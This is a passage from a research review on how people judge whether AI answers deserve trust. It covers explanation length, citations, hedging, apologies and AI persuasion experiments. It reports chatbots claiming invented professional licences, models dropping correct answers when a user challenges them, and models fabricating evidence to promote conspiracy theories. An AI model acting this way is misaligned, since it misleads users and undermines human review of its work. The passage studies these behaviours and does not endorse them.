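People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, even though the answer itself was the same at every length. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the researchers' statistics suggest that this difference is not real.

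Statements of certainty also had a strong effect. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because people who correctly doubted the model seldom knew a better answer.

GPT-3.5 could be made to write explanations that supported an answer or cast doubt on it. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it justified the doubt by writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

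Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model with fairly good internal confidence writes explanations that don't convey it. One is RLHF, since raters tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. The other is that once a model has written "The answer is B", it continues with the most likely text, which is usually an argument for B. They didn't test either reason, but comparing explanations from the same model before and after RLHF would help, because the second cause should operate in both versions.

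The detail in AI answers can also carry over into users' own work. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied on AI advice gave more detailed answers but missed key information because they had not checked the output thoroughly. The study attributes the extra detail to the model's wordiness. A manager who reads such an answer may take the detail as a sign of the employee's competence.

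AI advice can also raise people's confidence in their own answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi that used questions AI models usually get wrong, such as visual details from films. With AI advice, the share of people who admitted they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Because the researchers chose questions that AI would answer badly, the result doesn't show whether AI advice helps on average, but it suggests that wrong advice contains very little to warn people.

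### Speed and apparent ease

People who answer quickly are usually surer of themselves than people who hesitate, and observers know this. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a human or an artificial agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident each choice seemed from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to faster choices, and to easy choices if these were correct.

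Participants also gave higher ratings to machines. In the first experiment, a robot averaged 54 and a person 46, though the same statistical rules generated the behaviour of both. The gap remained when only the label differed, with 57 for "a computer algorithm" and 48 for a person. It was smaller in a quiz about countries' populations, at 63 against 59. Ratings did not differ overall when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In all the experiments that compared the two on objective tasks, participants judged the machine more trustworthy and more competent than the person. They also changed their own answers more often on the machine's advice.

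In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. Both then got 65% right, but participants still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55. Evidently, one cause is that a good reputation affects how people interpret each new answer, even when that reputation no longer applies.

A chatbot's speed depends on the length of its answer, the hardware and how many other people are using it, so a fast reply is weak evidence that the answer was easy. A slow reply can make the answer seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people the same model, GPT-4o, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 with the shortest delay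 and about 6.1 with the longer ones. Among those who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, although the software was holding back text that the model had already begun to produce.

Trust ratings did not differ between the delays, so this is evidence about perceived care rather than trust. A reasoning model may take longer because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But a company could add a pause to any chatbot, and users would have no way to tell which kind of delay they were seeing.

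### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation seems harder to fake than a confident tone because readers can look it up, but this protects them only if enough of them do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

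People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. They found the relevant links by searching the web for each finished answer and attaching the top results, so the chatbot had not used those links as sources.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, and hardly anyone can confirm a claim that way. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so random citations seem to stop raising trust once someone looks at them. But the experiment doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have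 been the ones who checked.

Votes on competing chatbots provide larger but less controlled evidence. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two anonymous models that could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split each answer into claims and check whether the cited page supported each one. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in an extended Bradley-Terry model. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either kind would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%.

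These are correlations, so an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won for another reason. Results from scientific questions are more encouraging. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, supporting citations helped an answer win and irrelevant ones hurt its chances. The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong as on Search Arena. People who know a field's literature may recognise an irrelevant paper from its title.

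Even on scientific questions, people can prefer an answer because it cites more works. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations almost decided votes on literature reviews, and that answers discussing a few important works in depth often lost to answers with longer lists. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred a greater variety of citations but fewer in total. The two results are compatible if judges like to see many different works and dislike seeing the same few repeated. Judges in the second study also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot that fault without opening a source, but they have to open the source to check whether a real paper supports the claim.

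### Fluent text with missing content

People sometimes miss a fault even when the evidence is on the screen. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text beside what appeared to be the same text translated into Chinese and back. It was actually a ChatGPT paraphrase, written to be easy to read. A researcher made a second version by restoring content that the paraphrase had simplified or left out. Some participants read simple stories, and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*.

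| | Overlap with the original's content words | Rated quality, 1 to 7 | Trust, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easy version | 0.38 | 5.27 | 6.70 |
| Simple story, faithful version | 0.71 | 5.85 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations*, easy version | 0.14 | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations*, faithful version | 0.45 | 5.23 | 6.57 |

With the simple stories, people noticed that the faithful version was better and trusted the system more. With the *Meditations*, they rated the two versions about equally, although the easy version had lost far more of the original. Automatic measures that compare a text with its source detected the difference. Mao and colleagues call the problem an evaluability gap, because participants could see the source but could not, or did not, use it to judge what was missing.

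The experiment used only two texts of each kind, and they differed in age, genre and length as well as difficulty. The researchers also tested the easy and faithful versions in different periods, so participants' growing familiarity with AI may have affected the comparison. Some may just have preferred a readable version of Marcus Aurelius. But participants could read both the original and the translation, which most users of translation software can't do.

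### False professional credentials

A professional licence is close to an ideal sign in Bacharach and Gambetta's sense, because it takes years to earn and its holder can lose it, but a chatbot can claim to have one without earning it. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that user-made "therapist" chatbots on Instagram had told people they were licensed and had invented licence numbers when pressed. Like a random citation, an invented licence number can reassure people who do not look it up.

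Regulators can act against such claims without settling whether the advice is any good. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, which hosts chatbot characters, had deceptively presented chatbots as mental health services. That same month, Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from using terms that imply a health care licence.

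The US Federal Trade Commission had already completed a case about legal advice against DoNotPay, which advertised its product as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Commission, the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order of 2025 bars it from making such claims without evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because users cannot check these claims from inside a conversation. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen protects users less, particularly if the chatbot character keeps saying that it is a doctor.

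### When good writing is a valid sign

Better models often write clearer and more detailed answers, so a reader who prefers such answers will often choose the better model. Participants in the translation study were right to prefer the faithful versions of the simple stories, and voters on *SciArena* favoured citations that supported the text. On Miroyan and colleagues' platform, reasoning models did best in the votes even though they cited fewer sources than comparable models, partly because they filtered out irrelevant pages. Voters there also cared less about length when they wanted a simple fact.

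Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence, gives the exact worth of a sign:

odds of being right, given the sign = overall odds of being right × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign)

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer the same 100 questions. The weak model writes short answers and gets 60 right, while the strong one writes long answers and gets 90 right. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can give it a 75% chance of being right (150 of 200), or 90% if it is long. The weak model's developer then trains it to write long answers too, without improving its accuracy. Now every answer is long, and a long answer has only a 75% chance of being right.

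The correlation therefore holds best when models differ widely in ability and nobody has trained the weaker ones to imitate the stronger ones' style. It helps a reader choose between models more than between answers from the same model, which may write equally well whether it is right or wrong. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had to judge answers from the same model, and length misled them.

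Training on people's preferences weakens the correlation between style and accuracy whenever style is easier to improve. Mao and colleagues warn that if evaluators keep choosing the text that feels better overall, their feedback may favour readable outputs that omit or change what the source says. They suggest asking evaluators to judge readability and faithfulness separately. Similarly, developers could run a check like the one in Search Arena during training and reward only the citations that support their claims. Readers could then infer something about the evidence behind an answer from the number of citations, as long as the model did not learn to get unsupported citations past the check.

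## Hedges, apologies and changes of mind as signs of humility

An assistant that sometimes says "I'm not sure" can seem more honest than one that never does. Its hedges could also help users more than length or a list of sources, by showing which answers need checking. But hedges are useful in this way only if the assistant hedges more often when it is wrong.

Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 80 right and hedges on 20 answers. The first hedges on 16 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its right ones, while the second hedges at random.

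| | Informative hedges | Random hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged answers that are right | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hedged answers that are right | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted by a user who trusts only unhedged ones | 4 | 16 |
| Right answers the same user sets aside | 4 | 16 |

The two assistants sound equally modest, and a user who cannot check the answers cannot tell them apart. If the hedges are random, a user who sets aside the hedged answers loses 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones. If the modest tone also makes the unhedged answers more convincing, the user is worse off than with no hedges.

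### How hedges change reliance

In an early experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that got half the questions wrong. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of which answers were right.

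| | Agreement with the engine | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy when the engine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges made people rely on the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. But participants did about as well with no AI. The AI was so poor that almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped.

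Random hedges would probably have lowered participants' accuracy if the engine had been right more often. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the engine was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the engine was right. These effects nearly cancel for an engine that is right half the time. If people reacted in the same way to an engine that was right 80% of the time, each random hedge would lower their accuracy by about 6 points (0.2 × 15.2 − 0.8 × 11.7). For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives a drop of about 1 point.

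Most participants read meaning into the hedges anyway. Of the 186 who saw them, 102 thought the engine hedged because it had trouble with that particular question, and a few suspected it wanted to seem human and thoughtful. Hedges did not change how trustworthy people found the engine, but first-person hedges made them less keen to use it (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

Kim and colleagues' results show little sign that hedging on some answers made the others more convincing. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers, close to the 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7%, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether that increase was real.

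The effect of a hedge depends heavily on its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Readers can miss milder hedges. Participants in *But it sounded confident* rated a chatbot's medical answers as confident even when it wrote "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration".

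Showing doubt graphically can even increase reliance. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people the same AI answers to hard medical questions, with the model's uncertainty displayed in different ways. Shading individual words according to the model's uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often than showing no uncertainty did. Giving each step of the argument an uncertainty score made them less likely to check the answer on the web. Neither display made them reliably more accurate. Perhaps shading a few words makes the rest of the text look checked. The shading also showed how likely the model was to choose a given word, not whether the sentence was true.

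Users could learn from experience whether an assistant is wrong more often when it expresses doubt, but they would need to find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. When participants received feedback after each conversation, their reliance came to depend on how accurate the assistant had been. Without feedback, repeated exposure did not change how much they relied on it. People who ask a chatbot about things they can't check get no such feedback.

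An AI system can earn deserved trust by expressing doubt when that doubt is informative. Kim and colleagues describe a study of a music recommender (Radensky et al., 2023) in which accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Music is an easy case, though, because listeners soon know whether they like a song.

### Refusals and displays of humility

Admitting ignorance can make a human adviser's other answers more believable, but it doesn't seem to do the same for AI systems. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a system's responses to 18 questions. The system refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. In every group, half of the answers it did give were wrong. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate or confident when the system sometimes refused than when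 it never did.

People were right not to give the system credit for refusing some questions, since the refusals did nothing to improve its other answers. A system that declined only the questions it would have got wrong might not get credit either, but the experiment didn't include one, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed the difference.

Refusals did not lower the system's overall rating for warmth, competence, trust and usefulness, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. These people rated a system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale, and they were also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

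Research on human experts suggests that seeming arrogant lowers trust more than seeming humble raises it. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) had 317 people read about a researcher studying treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said the researcher was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and in another that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A third version described only the research, which was the same in all three.

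The humble researcher scored 6.43 for trustworthiness, the neutral one 6.17 and the assertive one 5.62. Only the assertive researcher's score clearly differed from the neutral researcher's. People also did not believe the humble researcher's findings any more than the neutral researcher's.

Chatbot users may be divided over whether confidence makes a chatbot more trustworthy. Aalborg University describes a study of 24 people in which confident answers made a chatbot seem more competent, but some participants found "I'm not sure" more honest, and one lost trust as soon as the chatbot became too assertive.

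### Apologies and corrections

There is better evidence that a chatbot can gain trust by admitting a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then repeated a health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the myth.

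All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when the expert corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern. Sen and Lee had scripted both the mistake and the correction, so Drew was no better at finding errors in one group than in another. One participant nevertheless said the correction had "reinforced my trust in him providing accurate information".

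The experiment had no group in which Drew's error went uncorrected and no group in which Drew made no error, so self-correction may have raised trust, or correction by somebody else may have lowered it. Sen and Lee cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. If that result holds for chatbots, a company could gain trust when its chatbot makes errors and then fixes them. To know whether the chatbot deserves that trust, users would need to know how many errors it leaves uncorrected.

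In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between chatbot apologies that were followed by the same correction. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake. But when the chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers to a woman, they preferred an apology that acknowledged how she felt, and when it had invented a reference, they had no clear preference. The study did not measure trust or include a version without an apology, so it shows only which apologies people like.

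Unlike a person's apology, a chatbot's usually can't be a commitment to do better, because a conversation does not change the model's parameters. The chatbot may avoid the mistake for the rest of the conversation and then repeat it with the next user.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews studies of robots in which explanations, apologies and promises were consistently the best ways to restore trust. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), these responses become less effective as errors accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than if it had given a simpler response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites experiments in which none of these methods fully restored trust after repeated failures. People can see a robot drop the same box twice, but they may not notice a chatbot's second error, in which case its apology for the first could remain effective.

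### Giving way when challenged

Changing one's mind is a sign of humility only if it is done for a good reason. A model that drops a correct answer because the user seems doubtful is being sycophantic, but it looks open-minded to a user who doesn't know the answer.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Each model judged whether a review was genuine and was then challenged. The challenge "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" contains no information about the review, but it led models to change between 4% and 11% of their answers, depending on the model.

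In a second challenge, the model was told that it was wrong and that the user believed the opposite. The models then reversed between 15% and 34% of their answers. On average, they went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. This is partly because the models had more right answers to abandon, since about 60% of their first answers were right. But they were also about twice as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, abandoning roughly a third of their right answers and correcting about 15% of their wrong ones.

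The exact drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the reversals imply a fall of about 13 points but Jittham reports 6.3. People barely beat chance at the task, so the models may also have had little reason to keep their original answers. All six models are older ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, accuracy fell in all of them, and the reasoning models changed their answers only slightly less often than the others.

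Human review often consists of a person questioning a model's work, and it becomes less reliable when the model gives up right answers under questioning. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer who doesn't know the answers says each time that the answer seems wrong. If the model gives up 30% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, it drops 24 right answers and corrects three wrong ones, leaving 59 right. The reviewer sees 27 polite corrections and may conclude that the review caught 27 errors, when it actually caught three and introduced 24.

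If the model adopts whatever view the reviewer suggests, the reviewer also loses an independent opinion. The model's agreement adds no evidence, yet the record shows that a person and a model reached the same conclusion. The reviewer could instead ask the question again in a new conversation without revealing any opinion, or request evidence that someone can check.

Instructions can make a model hold more firmly to correct answers, as they did for Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant, but the developer may have to accept lower ratings.

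### Whether raters penalise doubt

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that models sound sure of themselves because of how companies train them. In DeVilling's account, human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so RLHF teaches models to make assertions they cannot support. DeVilling offers examples and philosophical analysis but no new data on raters.

Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Satisfaction with refusals was nearly two points lower than satisfaction with answers on a five-point scale. Giving a reason for a refusal, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare but made little difference when they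 were frequent.

Participants disliked individual refusals but did not think less of the system as a whole. Raters in RLHF usually compare single answers, so their ratings would capture the dislike but not the unchanged opinion of the system. A reward model trained on ratings like these would score a wrong answer above an honest refusal.

This is good evidence about flat refusals and weaker evidence about hedges. A hedge such as "I think it's the second drug, but check with a pharmacist" still gives the user an answer, and raters may mind it much less than a refusal. Developers can also instruct their raters to value accuracy, which Nahar and colleagues did not do with their participants. A direct test would compare the same model before and after RLHF and measure how well its hedges predict its errors.

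Tests of accuracy can discourage doubt too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess, however slim its chances. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

p − k(1 − p)

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. A developer can use the same rule as a reward in training, provided that the training questions have known answers.

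### Training models to state doubt accurately

Several methods try to make a model's expressions of doubt informative. Nahar and colleagues describe R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer questions it is confident about and refuse the rest. Such training can make a model refuse too often. They cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented facts among the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered, so users can learn little from its refusals about how hard a question is.

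Other methods keep the answer and adjust its wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a fine-tuning method that Eikema and colleagues introduced in 2025. It brought models' hedges closer to their actual uncertainty. But the same paper cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

A developer can also add doubt from outside the model. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) describes CERTA, which was built for systems that look up a text before answering. CERTA measures how similar the question, text and answer are in meaning, then gives the model the scores and tells it to be honest about its certainty. Users can choose to see only "I don't know" when certainty is low. In tests with two models on 90 question-text pairs, CERTA helped identify uncertain answers and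 reduced excessive agreement.

Di Scala and colleagues did not test whether people trusted the system more or relied on it more wisely. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to truth. One of their questions is how long a goldfish's memory lasts. If the system found a page repeating the myth that it lasts three seconds, the page would match both the question and the answer, so CERTA could report high certainty in a false answer.

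Accurate internal confidence does not help users if the wording hides it, so DeVilling proposes direct statements above 90% confidence, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and prominent doubt below 60%. Developers would also have to test how readers interpret each phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers worded with "I'm pretty sure" only about half the time, so using that phrase for an answer that is 90% likely to be right could lead users to rely on it too little.

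## Experiments on AI persuasion and accuracy

When a chatbot changes someone's mind, that person has relied on it, but the reliance is justified if good evidence led them to give up a false belief. Persuasion shows misplaced trust when the chatbot's claims were false or misleading, or when it was serving someone else's interests without the person's knowledge. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they measure only how much people's views changed.

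### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The largest experiment to measure both persuasion and accuracy comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each model was instructed to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among these participants minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

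To measure accuracy, the researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied four things:

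- **Scale.** Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion.
- **Personalisation.** Giving a model information about the participant, or training it on such information, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.
- **Prompting.** A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.
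- **Post-training**, the training a model receives after it has learned to continue text. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. For two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3.

With this reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to stay limited to companies that can afford the largest models.

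### Why persuasive models were less accurate

Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, though not always. The table gives four comparisons, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama with the persuasion reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
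| Llama told to use fabricated information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

Prompting also had a large effect on accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was told to use other strategies.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of the pattern. The March 2025 model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release.

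On this account, false claims are a by-product of saying more and do not themselves make a model persuasive. Two results support this. Telling Llama to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. A model that has to supply 25 facts instead of 10 may run out of accurate ones.

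The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, compared with five and one.

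These results show that the models influenced people's opinions, but they do not show that people misplaced their trust. The study mainly measured opinions on political questions, most of which have no correct answer, so a change of opinion cannot count as an error. But people treat detail as a sign of competence, as they do long explanations and lists of citations, and the models that gave the most detail in this study were often the least accurate.

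### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims matters so much, AI should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) |
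|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

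The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Length, speed and the number of claims changed together, so this comparison alone cannot show which mattered. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

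The strongest evidence of misplaced trust in this study is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. They apparently judged how informative the conversation was by how much information it seemed to contain. Since they did not know who was writing, the problem lies in how people judge text, and a human who could write as fast as an AI might benefit from it too.

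*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested persuasion on questions that had right answers. AI persuaders changed participants' answers more often than human persuaders did. The AI persuaders were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can influence what people do with their money, but not that anyone was deceived, because a person can have good reasons to give more to a real charity.

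The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories test misplaced trust better than policy opinions do, because most are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for or against it.

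| Model | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

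The prompts allowed the models to invent evidence unless the instructions required accuracy. On average, arguing for the truth did not consistently make the model more persuasive, but it did produce the largest changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Costello and colleagues also measured participants' trust in AI before telling them that the chatbot might have lied. In the first experiment, agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against it. Participants also thought the model that promoted the theory made stronger arguments, offered more new information and was more collaborative, but they rated the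 two models as equally unbiased. The second experiment had similar results, though the difference in trust was less certain. In one sentence about all four experiments, the paper reports higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories, but this contradicts the abstract and the discussion and is probably a mistake.

Participants therefore trusted AI no more after talking to the accurate persuader than after talking to the inaccurate one, and probably slightly less. The difference is small, and the false claims may not have caused it. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the model that argued for a theory also validated their existing views, which can raise trust by itself. More important, trust rose even after a conversation in which more than a quarter of the model's supporting claims were false. The trust question was about AI in general, so participants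 may have carried the extra trust into conversations with other chatbots.

People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, whether the model was right or wrong. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but left its ability to argue against them roughly intact. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking each claim separately would turn up few errors.

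This result seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not make Llama more persuasive about politics. The topics may explain the difference. Most policy debates have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader gains little by making up others. Far fewer true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a persuader who has to stick to them loses more persuasive power.

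Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 argued against a conspiracy theory in most conversations when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but most had not done so at the time of the study.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one, left participants in the first experiment believing the theory about 6 points less than at the start. But GPT-4o had the full transcript of the first conversation, and the correction followed immediately. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to suspect a problem before seeking a correction.

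Participants were more careful in public than in private. In the last experiment, they wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they were to post them. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Covert and open persuasion

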